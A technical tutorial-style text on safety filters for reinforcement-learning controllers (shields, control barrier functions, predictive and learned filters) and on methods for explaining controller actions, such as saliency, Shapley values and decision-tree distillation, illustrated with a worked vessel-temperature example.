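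It is difficult to keep the machine in its recoverable set, the states from which it can continue to stay within its limits. Shields, control barrier functions and predictive filters try to do this in different ways.

### Shields

A shield needs a finite list of states and actions, and a model that gives the probability of each next state. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual construction. Let risk(x, h) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from state x. The risk of taking action u first is then

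risk(x, u, h) = the sum over next states x′ of P(x′ | x, u) × risk(x′, h − 1)

The program starts at h = 0, where the risk is 1 in states that already violate a limit and 0 in all others, and increases h one step at a time. The shield then allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold.

Suppose the vessel is hot, and that from a "very hot" state even the best cooling fails 10% of the time. Cooling now leads to the very hot state with a probability of 5%, and otherwise to a state without risk, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Doing nothing leads there with a probability of 40%, a risk of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield permits only cooling. With 0.05, it permits both. If every action exceeds the threshold, Rieder and colleagues' shield permits only the one with the lowest risk. (The next section covers their explanations of these decisions.)

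The threshold limits the risk of a single decision, calculated as if the safest possible actions follow. A policy that takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps causes a violation in 63% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so the threshold has to be far below the risk acceptable for a whole run. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world with slippery ground and lava, where the threshold determines how far from the lava the learner must stay.

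The list of states quickly becomes too long. If each measurement is divided into 100 intervals, two measurements give 10,000 states, but the Ant's 24 measurements would give 10⁴⁸. Engineers therefore usually model only what matters for safety, such as the distance to an obstacle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full model by training a critic to estimate the probability that a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time, with similar task performance. However, the critic's estimate can be wrong, so it does not provide the guarantee that a correct model would.

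### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* b(x) measures the margin to the edge of a safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. In its simplest form, the condition on each action is

b(x(next)) − b(x) ≥ −α b(x), with α between 0 and 1

The margin may therefore shrink by at most the fraction α in one step. A margin that starts at zero or above can never become negative, so the state stays in the set. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest value of

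(u − policy's command)²

For the hot side of the vessel, b(x) = 2.5 − x. Suppose the deviation is 2.3 and the policy outputs u = +0.1. The next deviation would be 1.2 × 2.3 + 0.1 = 2.86, which is beyond recovery. With α = 1, the filter only has to keep the next deviation within 2.5:

2.76 + u ≤ 2.5, or u ≤ −0.26

The closest permitted command to +0.1 is therefore −0.26. A smaller α makes the filter act earlier:

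| α | Deviation above which the filter changes a command of +0.1 | Command at a deviation of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.44 |

The method works only if some permitted command meets the condition everywhere in the set. For the vessel, full cooling always does, because it raises the margin by 20%:

2.5 − (1.2x − 0.5) = 1.2 × (2.5 − x)

The damage limit would not work as the edge of the set because, with b(x) = 5 − x and α = 1, even full cooling does not meet the condition when the deviation exceeds 4.58.

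Schoellig and colleagues note that a valid barrier function is generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems and usually covers only part of the recoverable set. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* approximates the whole set by working backwards from the violations on a grid of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does not need a large safe set in advance. At each step, it searches for a plan of T commands, u(0) to u(T − 1), that minimises

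(u(0) − policy's command)²

while every predicted state stays within the limits and the last one lies in a small region where a simple controller can hold the machine indefinitely. As in model predictive control, the machine carries out only u(0) before the filter plans again. If the policy's own command allows such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

If the model is correct, the filter can always find a valid plan, because the rest of the previous plan still leads to the small region and the simple controller can extend it by one step.

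Suppose this region contains all vessel deviations up to 1. With a 20-step plan, the filter changes the command at a deviation of 2.3 from +0.1 to −0.31, close to the exact calculation's −0.26. With a ten-step plan, it finds no solution, because full cooling lowers the deviation only to 1.26 in that time. If the ten-step filter had been running from the start, it would have kept the deviation within 2.26. Longer plans let the filter allow more of the recoverable set but need more computing at every step.

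*Model predictive shielding* is a simpler version that simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. For the vessel, it could simulate the policy's command followed by full cooling, and check whether the deviation comes back to 1.

### A disturbance shrinks the safe set

Now let an unpredictable disturbance w of up to 0.1 in either direction act on the vessel:

x(next) = 1.2x + u + w

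To guarantee safety, full cooling must be enough even when the disturbance adds heat at every step:

1.2x − 0.5 + 0.1 ≤ x, or x ≤ 2.0

The recoverable set therefore shrinks from 2.5 to 2.0. At a deviation of 2.3, where a moderate command was previously enough, even full cooling no longer guarantees recovery, and in the worst case the deviation passes 5 at the 13th step. At 1.8, the filter must now keep 2.16 + u + 0.1 at or below 2.0, so it again replaces +0.1 with −0.26. Each further 0.1 of disturbance shrinks the set by another 0.5, until nothing is left at a disturbance of 0.5.

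A predictive filter also has to allow for disturbances that add up, which could shift the vessel's deviation by 2.6 over ten steps if uncorrected. Brunke and colleagues describe the standard solution, *tube-based* control, in which a second controller keeps the real state close to the plan. If this controller uses −0.7 times the difference from the plan, the difference halves at each step before the next disturbance arrives, so it never exceeds 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The correction needs up to 0.14 of the command, which leaves 0.36 for the plan. The planned deviation can then be at most 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8, and the real one at most 2.0, the same limit as before.

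### Filtering during training

A filter can also protect the machine while a policy learns, because it checks random trial actions like any others. In a simulated example from Schoellig and colleagues, a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it by moving left and right, while staying between −1 and 2.4 on its track. A control barrier function corrected the learner's actions throughout training. The filtered learner stayed within the limits and reached high returns in fewer trials than an unfiltered one. One likely reason is that an attempt ends when the cart runs off the track, so fewer of the filtered learner's attempts were cut short.

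A policy trained in this way may never learn to avoid danger without the filter. Suppose the vessel's policy always outputs +0.1. The filter with α = 1 lets the deviation rise to 2.5 and then applies full cooling at every step. No violation occurs, so the policy receives no penalty, but if the filter fails for a single step, the deviation jumps to 3.1 and the vessel is lost.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this reliance in a simulated navigation task. Their filter treats the robot as a point whose velocity v it can set directly. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle and a an arrow of length 1 pointing away from it. The robot may approach at a speed of at most αh, where α is now a rate per second. If it is faster than that, the filter uses

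safe v = v + (−αh − a·v) × a

where a·v is the speed away from the obstacle. For instance, with h = 0.5 metres and α = 1, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways slows to 0.5 m/s towards it and keeps its sideways speed. This formula replaces the search for the closest safe action, so it is fast enough for thousands of simulated robots.

The full method also changes the reward. It subtracts a penalty when the policy's action breaks the barrier condition and another that grows with the filter's correction. Each policy then faced 1,000 random test environments:

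| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained only with the filter did worse, once the filter was switched off, than one trained without any safety measure. Adding the reward during training largely solved this problem. Training with the reward alone worked almost as well in this test, but when Yang, Werner and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, its success rate fell to 87.6%, compared with 91.7% for the filter and reward together. The filter also prevented violations during training, which a reward cannot do.

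Yang, Werner and colleagues then trained a humanoid in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter hard to use. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed 30 cm steps that a policy trained without the additions failed to climb. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations. In the navigation task, removing the filter raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3%, so keeping the filter is safer where state estimates are accurate enough.

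Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems, because the policy has not adapted to the corrections. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for robots with many joints, reports lower returns when the policy does not train through the filter. Engineers can record how often the filter corrects the policy's actions and by how much, both during training and in use, because corrections that remain frequent mean the policy has not learned the limits.

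### Filters built on learned models

Many machines lack reliable equations for building a filter. A learned model can replace the equations, but the filter may allow an unfamiliar action because the model wrongly predicts that it is safe.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, therefore add a condition to the predictive filter. It must keep the plan within the limits and also within the region where an ensemble's predictions are trustworthy. For each part of the state, the program computes

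certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

Noise variance is the randomness that the networks predict in the machine itself, and disagreement variance is the spread between their average predictions. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, the certainty is 0.8. Certainty stays close to 1 in a noisy but familiar region and falls towards 0 in an unfamiliar one. The two offline hybrids that Swazinna and colleagues tested had trouble distinguishing these two kinds of region.

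The filter computes an ellipsoid of possible states for each step instead of a single predicted state, and the whole ellipsoid must satisfy both conditions. The proof that the ellipsoids contain the real states assumes that the model has negligible bias in the trusted region and does not underestimate the noise. The machine also needs a safe controller to collect the first data. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version on standard simulated tasks. It was substantially safer during training than earlier filters with neural-network models, and it performed as well as MBPO, the model-based method the researchers started from.

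Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter itself by reinforcement learning, entirely inside the learned model:

1. An ensemble learns the dynamics from an initial set of recordings.
2. The filter practises in the model. It earns 1 for each step that is both safe and predictable, and a large penalty if the state fails a safety limit or the model becomes too uncertain.
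3. Once the filter passes a test, it corrects the policy's actions on the real system while the policy learns.
4. The new recordings improve the model, so the trusted region grows and the next filter can permit more.

The filter's output sets a boundary between permitted and blocked actions. For a single command between −1 and 1, an output of 0.5 permits only commands of at least 0, and raising the output to 0.9 raises that minimum to 0.8. A small penalty on the size of the output keeps the filter from blocking more than necessary. In simulations of walking and of balancing a pole on a cart, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods and performed at least as well. The result depends on the model being accurate wherever the ensemble is confident. The certainty condition does not help if all the ensemble's networks make the same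 mistake, as in the vessel example in the section on learned models.

### Learned recovery on a real arm

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, tested a learned safety check on a real robot arm. They wanted to reduce failures that need a person's help, such as breaking an object or pushing it out of reach. Before the arm practises, the program trains a task policy, a recovery policy that moves away from near-failures, and a world model that predicts failures. At each step, the world model simulates the task policy for H steps and adds up the predicted failure costs c:

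c(0) + γ c(1) + … + γᴴ c(H)

If the total exceeds a limit, the recovery policy chooses the action. The task policy continues to learn, but the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed.

The three tasks were pushing a fragile object to a target behind a wall, pushing an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven turf while keeping it inside a marked area. For each task, an operator spent 30 to 60 minutes recording successes, recoveries and failures. Over 50 practice episodes per task, the method reduced the number of failing steps by an average of 73.1% compared with Uni-O4, the same learning method without the safety check. Because this measure counts steps, one long failure could weigh more than several short ones.

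The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, measured as the change in the arm's return from before to after practice, averaged over the tasks. Uni-O4 improved by 15.0% on the same measure, but it started with lower returns on all three tasks and finished with lower returns on two. The experiment provides good evidence of fewer failures, but little evidence of better learning because the returns varied widely.

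In simulation, the method reduced failed episodes by an average of 43.6%, but each task still had between 879 and 3,393 of them in a million steps. On the simulated ball task, replacing the world model with a simple safety critic raised the number of failures from 879 to 1,687. Keeping the world model but replacing the recovery policy with a planner raised it to 2,023. This suggests that recovery demonstrations contain useful information that a planner cannot easily find.

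A learned filter can also adjust an action instead of handing control to another policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) adds small corrections to a trained policy's commands so that a robot hand is less likely to drop the object it is turning. Training the correction takes about four hours and leaves the original policy unchanged.

### When the assumptions are wrong

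Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions made in formulating the problem. A filter's guarantee therefore covers only the model, measurements and hazards that the engineer assumed.

If the model is wrong, the filter sets the wrong limit. With the vessel model that overestimates cooling, for example, it would permit deviations of up to 3.75. One remedy is to treat prediction errors as a disturbance. If recent predictions have been wrong by up to 0.1, the filter keeps the deviation within 2.0 instead of 2.5. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies this to camera-based models, with a filter that compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes stricter as the errors grow. However, errors measured during gentle operation may not reveal that the model is wrong about full cooling. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026)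 instead computes a shield for a set of models that fit the data. The shield guarantees the chosen level of safety on the real system with a stated confidence, both during training and in use. It restricts the learner less as more data arrive.

*A wrong measurement* can make a filter fail even if its model is perfect. Suppose the thermometer reads 0.1 too low. The filter with α = 1 then allows the true deviation to reach 2.62 instead of 2.5. Even if full cooling starts immediately, the deviation passes 5 after another 17 steps. Engineers can add an extra margin to prevent this if they know how large the error can be.

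A safety check does not intervene for *a missing hazard*, one it was not designed or trained to detect. The barrier that Yang, Werner and colleagues used for stairs keeps the swinging foot away from the next step but does not check whether the foot on the ground is about to slip. Li and colleagues' world model learns from recorded failures, so it may also miss hazards that are not in those records. As with missing rules in a simulator, the remedy is to add each hazard once someone discovers it.

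### Limits that conflict

Two limits can each be reasonable but together leave no permitted command. At a deviation of 2.3, the vessel's temperature limit requires u ≤ −0.26. Suppose a pressure limit in the cooling pipes also requires u ≥ −0.2. The filter's optimisation has no solution, and the program needs a rule for what to do in that case.

Schoellig and colleagues describe the use of a *slack variable* ε, which lets the filter exceed a less important limit at a price. If the engineer gives the temperature priority, the filter minimises

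(u − policy's command)² + λ₁ε + λ₂ε²

with u ≤ −0.26, u ≥ −0.2 − ε and ε ≥ 0. The result is u = −0.26 and ε = 0.06, so the pressure limit gives way by the smallest possible amount. In convex problems such as this one, a large enough λ₁ ensures that the filter exceeds the pressure limit only when it has no alternative. In *FAITH*'s simulations, a humanoid similarly gives up its balance after a very hard push so that it falls away from a forbidden region, protecting its head and hands.

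It is better to design the filter around both limits. If cooling can never exceed 0.2, it offsets the 20% growth only up to a deviation of 1. A filter that kept the deviation within 1 would prevent the conflict at 2.3.

### Filters that refuse too much

A filter that rejects every action prevents the unsafe ones but makes the machine useless. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this problem in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that appears only in the camera image. When the filter rejects an action, it brakes the ball. Its input is a latent state that summarises the image and the ball's motion. If the latent state omits the block, the filter cannot distinguish a safe push from one that hits the block.

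Mootz and colleagues tested three ways of producing the latent state. They adjusted each filter with *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from examples of dangerous actions. The program gave a danger score to 598 such actions and placed the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. A new dangerous action of the same kind then has at most a 2% chance of passing. In the tests, all three filters did accept about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but they differed in other ways:

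| Source of the latent state | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending at a wall | Runs ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate network trained on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

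The filter with the separate network prevented most collisions, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did without a filter. In that test, the filter used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions. The filter based on the ordinary world model met its overall 2% limit but accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block turned a safe action into a dangerous one. The filter based on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate network correctly distinguished 86% of the pairs.

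A filter can therefore have a low overall error rate and still almost never detect one type of hazard, so engineers need to test each type separately. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% guarantee does not extend to the actions that a planner selects. The results come from one maze and one world model.

Some excessive caution disappears as data accumulate. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cautious shield initially classifies almost every action as unsafe, so it relies mostly on its fallback until the first model update, after 1,000 episodes. Starting with an optimistic model avoids this, but the shield then classifies almost every action as safe before the data justify it.

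*VLPSA* (2026) adds a safety filter to vision-language-action policies without retraining them. The filter improved collision avoidance in every case. On some tasks the robot also succeeded more often, because fewer collisions ended its attempts early, but on others the filter hindered the robot.

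## Explaining why the controller chose an action

A safety filter can block an action without showing anyone why the policy chose it. An engineer needs to know why in order to find a faulty policy, approve an unusual action or investigate an accident. Researchers in *explainable reinforcement learning* try to provide this information. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify them. For someone checking a controller, it is practical to sort the methods by what they explain: which measurements mattered, what the controller predicts, what would have changed the action, or which simpler rule the policy resembles.

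### Which measurements mattered

*Saliency* measures how strongly the action responds to a small change in one measurement x_j:

saliency = | change in π(x) / small change in x_j |

The software that trains neural networks can compute this slope automatically, and averaging it over many states ranks the measurements. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a policy that runs the compressors of an industrial compressed-air system and uses about 4% less energy than the installed controller. As an engineer would expect from a sensible policy, the system pressure and the demand forecast influenced its decisions most, while readings from individual compressors mattered less.

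Saliency is a slope, so it only describes the effect of small changes in an input. Suppose the vessel's policy is u = −0.7x, limited to 0.5 in either direction, where x is the temperature deviation. Above a deviation of 0.71, the policy always outputs full cooling, so the temperature's saliency is zero even though the temperature alone determines the command.

*Shapley values* come from game theory and measure how much the action changes when the policy's input includes a measurement. Let f(C) be the average action when only the measurements in the set C are known. With n measurements, the contribution of measurement i is

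φ(i) = the sum over all sets C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C with i) − f(C) ]

where |C| is the number of measurements in C. Suppose a cooling controller knows whether the vessel is hot and whether the batch is reactive, and all four combinations are equally common. It cools with a strength of 0.5 if both are true, 0.3 if the vessel is hot but the batch is ordinary, and 0.1 otherwise. The average is 0.25. It rises to 0.4 if only "hot" is known and to 0.3 if only "reactive" is known. For a hot, reactive batch, the contributions are

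hot: ½ × [ (0.4 − 0.25) + (0.5 − 0.3) ] = 0.175

reactive: ½ × [ (0.3 − 0.25) + (0.5 − 0.4) ] = 0.075

They add up to 0.25, which is exactly the difference between this command and the average one.

The number of sets doubles with each added measurement, so the Ant's 24 measurements give about 16.8 million sets, each of which needs its own average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train one network to estimate the averages and another to estimate the contributions directly. They apply Shapley values to the action, to the return that follows it, and to the critic's prediction of that return. The resulting explanations can differ, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that explaining a prediction does not explain behaviour. For example, the outdoor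 temperature might strongly affect a plant's predicted energy cost without affecting which action the policy chooses.

Unknown measurements must also be filled in, and arbitrary values can produce impossible inputs, such as a parked car with spinning wheels. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by averaging only over states that the policy visits and that match the known measurements. However, this average can hide the policy's reliance on a wrong cue. One example is the vessel's clone that ignores the temperature and halves its previous command. As long as nothing disturbs the vessel, the temperature and the previous command each determine the other, so either is enough to predict the action. The formula then gives each of them half the credit, so the temperature appears to matter, whereas its saliency would correctly be zero.

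An engineer should therefore treat either result as a hypothesis. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that explanations based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the controller, are often subjective and impossible to disprove. They propose changing the scene and checking whether the behaviour changes as the map implies. If a map highlights a cyclist, the engineer can remove the cyclist in a simulator and check whether the car still brakes. Bezold and colleagues similarly give their policy hand-made inputs, including extreme ones, and check when it switches compressors on. Their reward formula penalises pressure above a reference value but not below it, so low pressure would be an especially useful input to test.

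### What the controller predicts

A critic reduces the whole future to one number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) instead estimates what will happen at each future step. If e(k, x, u) is the expected outcome k steps after the controller takes action u in state x, then

e(k, x, u) = the average of e(k − 1, x(next), π(x(next)))

so the program can learn the estimate for each step from the estimate for the step before. The outcome can be a reward or, for example, a temperature. The method also covers actions that the policy did not choose, which lets an engineer compare them.

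At a deviation of 2.3, for example, full cooling would lead to deviations of 2.26, 2.21 and 2.15. A command of +0.1 followed by full cooling would instead lead to 2.86, 2.93 and 3.02. The deviation would pass the damage limit of 5 at the twelfth step, so a ten-step forecast would show it rising but not passing the limit.

*Reward decomposition* splits the critic's estimate by subject instead of time. The engineer divides the reward into named parts, and the program trains a critic for each. With invented numbers for the vessel, the result might be:

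| Command | Energy | Overheating | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle cooling | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| Full cooling | −6 | −1 | −2 | −9 |

The policy chooses gentle cooling because it scores 4 better on energy and 1 better on wear, which outweighs scoring 2 worse on overheating. An engineer may decide this is a bad trade and change the reward. But if the log contains few cases of overheating, the true overheating figure could be −30 instead of −3, and the table would not show the error.

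A program can also search the training records for a similar situation and show what happened next. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared video clips of this kind, for a policy that plays Ms. Pac-Man, with a forecast of the rewards for each of the next 40 steps, a saliency map and a sentence describing the next action. The next section covers how well people understood these explanations. A past episode can mislead if it differs from the current situation in a way the sensors don't detect. For example, two batches in the vessel can have the same temperature but different reactivity.

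### What would have changed the action

A *counterfactual state* is a slightly different state in which the policy would have acted differently. Saulières notes that such explanations are still uncommon in reinforcement learning. The most informative one is usually the closest:

minimise the distance from x to x′, subject to π(x′) ≠ π(x)

Finding the smallest change in the measurements that would change the controller's action is slow for a neural network but fast for a *decision tree*, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests such as "is the deviation above 1.8?". Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which gives the action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) solves a small optimisation problem for each leaf with a different action. The solution is the smallest ε for which changing each measurement by at most ε can lead to that leaf.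 For a tree that plays the video game Pong, this took less than three seconds per state. A similar search on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

An engineer can compare the distance with the sensor's error. If the tree switches to full cooling at 1.8 and the thermometer reads 1.75 with a possible error of 0.1, the error alone could decide the action. The closest state may be physically impossible, such as one with a higher temperature but the same pressure in a sealed vessel. The engineer can rule this out by adding the known relation between temperature and pressure as a constraint.

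### Decision trees that copy a policy

Bastani and colleagues obtain their trees with VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to copy a neural network. It builds on DAgger, with the network as the expert, and keeps the best tree from all rounds. DAgger trains on all the labelled states equally, while VIPER draws its training examples with a probability proportional to

weight(x) = V(x) − (the lowest Q(x, u) over all actions u)

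V(x) is the expected return if the network acts, so the weight is how much the worst possible action would reduce that return. If V is 50 and the worst action gives a return of 49, the weight is 1. If the worst action destroys the equipment and gives a return of 0, the weight is 50, and the state appears in the training data 50 times as often. The weight depends on the critic, so a dangerous state doesn't appear more often if the critic fails to predict the danger.

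Without such weights, counting matching actions can favour a tree that copies nearly every action but still fails. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the best policy must turn at one point to reach its reward. In a 300-step version, a policy that differs from the best one only at that point earns nothing, while another that differs almost everywhere reaches a different reward and earns over 299 out of 300.

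In Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAgger, which does not use VIPER's weights, needed 7,967. Even so, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves, although a program can always list the rules behind any one of the tree's decisions.

A program can also check a tree for flaws that tests miss. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER's tree had only 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test runs. A logic solver then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, but it may have others, and nobody can search it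 as thoroughly. The proof applies only if the tree, rather than the network, controls the system.

A tree cannot always replace the network. On HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees limited to 1,024 leaves matched their networks on most tasks but scored much lower on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Trees whose leaves hold fixed values also turn a smooth command into steps. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree kept a simulated pole balanced in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions where the network had pushed gently. On real equipment, this could wear out the motor.

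### Fidelity

If the network stays in control and the tree only serves as an explanation, the engineer needs to know how closely they match. *Fidelity* is the share of decisions on which they agree:

fidelity = (test states in which both choose the same action) / (all test states)

For continuous commands, "the same" has to mean within some tolerance.

A tree with high fidelity can still be wrong about every dangerous decision. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If 0.5% of them are dangerous, a tree could get all 180 wrong and still have a fidelity of 99.5%. High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. One of Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man policies took the same action throughout its recorded games, so a tree with a single leaf would copy it perfectly in those games.

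*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used decision trees to copy the policies of five simulated drones. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9%, and only 7% of their disagreements with the policies occurred within two grid cells of another drone. The error rate in those states depends on how often the drones are that close. If they are that close in 20% of all states, the trees disagree with the policies in about 0.7% of those states. If they are that close in only 1%, the trees disagree in about 15% of them. Engineers should therefore measure fidelity separately in dangerous states.

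Farooq and Iqbal also derive a limit on how much riskier the network can be than its tree:

collision probability of the network ≤ collision probability of the tree + steps × (1 − fidelity)

With 200 steps, the last term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can never exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative. The original networks were therefore run for 10,000 episodes and collided in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. These runs, rather than the trees' fidelity to the networks, provide the evidence that the networks are safe.

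A tree can control a system better than the network it copies and still be a poor explanation of that network. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) copied a network that reroutes electricity in a small simulated grid into a tree. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. But the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. The tree's rules therefore show an operator how the grid is controlled only if the tree replaces the network.

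### Explaining a shield's decisions

One way around the problem of fidelity is to explain the safety check instead of the policy. A shield already lists the permitted actions for every state, but as a table that can have hundreds of thousands of entries. Rieder and colleagues turn the table into small decision trees. They first sort the states by the risk of the available actions:

- *Safe*: every action is within the permitted risk.
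- *Critical*: some actions are within it and others are not.
- *Dangerous*: every action exceeds it, but no violation has occurred yet.
- *Unsafe*: the system has already violated a limit.

The explanation has three levels. A Level 1 tree shows why the current state belongs to its category. A Level 2 tree shows which actions the shield permits in that part of the state space or, in a dangerous state, which action is least risky. Level 3 shows what could happen if a blocked action were taken. The program assumes that the controller takes the blocked action and always chooses the safest available action after that. It collects the most likely sequences that end in a violation until their total probability reaches the permitted risk.

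In their example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed:

1. Level 1: the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. Level 2: only braking is permitted because the distance is less than 5 metres. Above that, the car could keep its speed.
3. Level 3: at its present speed, the car would next be at position 5. From there it would hit the obstacle within two steps, even if it braked.

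Unlike a copy of a neural network, these trees match the shield exactly. Rieder and colleagues measured their size on simulated motorways and on an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes at Level 1 | Average nodes at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
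| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. On the largest task, a single tree replaces 232,216 entries with 555 nodes, and the two levels reduce this to about 102 nodes for any one question. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this task, just under 70 and 36.) In three of the six tasks, the two levels together are slightly larger than the single tree.

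The trees are small partly because people wrote some of the tests by hand. One test computes the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, so a single node can contain a lot of physics. Rieder and colleagues used size as their measure of clarity and did not test the trees with users. The explanations also depend on the shield's model. On the three-lane road with variable speed, a few crashes occurred during training because the model was not exact, and a tree would have shown the action that led to the crash as allowed. The trees also do not show why the policy chose an action. In a safe state, they show only that every action is allowed.

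### What each training method lets a checker see

A planner can show the path it predicts and the alternatives it rejected. The planner actually uses this predicted path to choose its action, but the prediction can be wrong. For instance, the vessel model that overestimates cooling would predict a recovery that does not happen.

A physics-based planner also displays quantities that people can check. In Salehi and Doncieux's work, the robot estimates how mass is distributed in a box, and anyone who knows what is inside can compare the contents with the estimate. A box counts as hazardous if all of its mass lies in one outer quarter of its length or width. The planner makes its final choice at random from the better commands, so some of its choices have no further explanation.

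*A policy trained in a simulator* is only a network, but the engineer still has the simulator. The engineer can set it to the state in question, try other actions, and vary the friction or the load to see whether the chosen action still works.

*An imitator* can show its nearest demonstrations, which are the recorded states closest to the current one, and what the expert did there. If all the vessel's demonstrations stay within a deviation of 0.02 and the deviation is now 0.4, the nearest one is 0.38 away, so the policy is extrapolating. Distance is harder to judge for camera images. In the chess experiment, a difference of a few millimetres determined whether the king fell over, but the images would have looked almost the same.

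*An offline learner* can show how well the log supports an action:

support = (log entries near x with an action near u) / (all log entries near x)

If the operators cooled in all 400 log entries near a deviation of 2, heating has zero support there, no matter how high the critic's score for it is. An action can also have high support and still be wrong, as gentle cooling was for the vessel's reactive batches.

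### Before use, before an action and after an incident

*Before use*, the engineer can spend days examining the whole policy. Tree copies, average saliency and hand-made inputs are most useful at this stage because they can reveal that the policy relies on a wrong cue, or suggest states to test on the real machine. The engineer doesn't have to read a whole tree. Farooq and Iqbal, whose trees have about 1,800 tests each, suggest extracting only the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

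*Before an action*, there may be little time to check it. A grid controller that acts every five minutes gives an operator time to compare its recommendation with an alternative. A person cannot review ten decisions a second, but a program can still compute the support or the distance to the nearest demonstration, and slow the machine or call a person when an action is unusual. Rieder and colleagues' Level 2 trees took between one and four seconds to build, which is too slow for a car that has to brake, but engineers could build them in advance because each tree covers a group of states.

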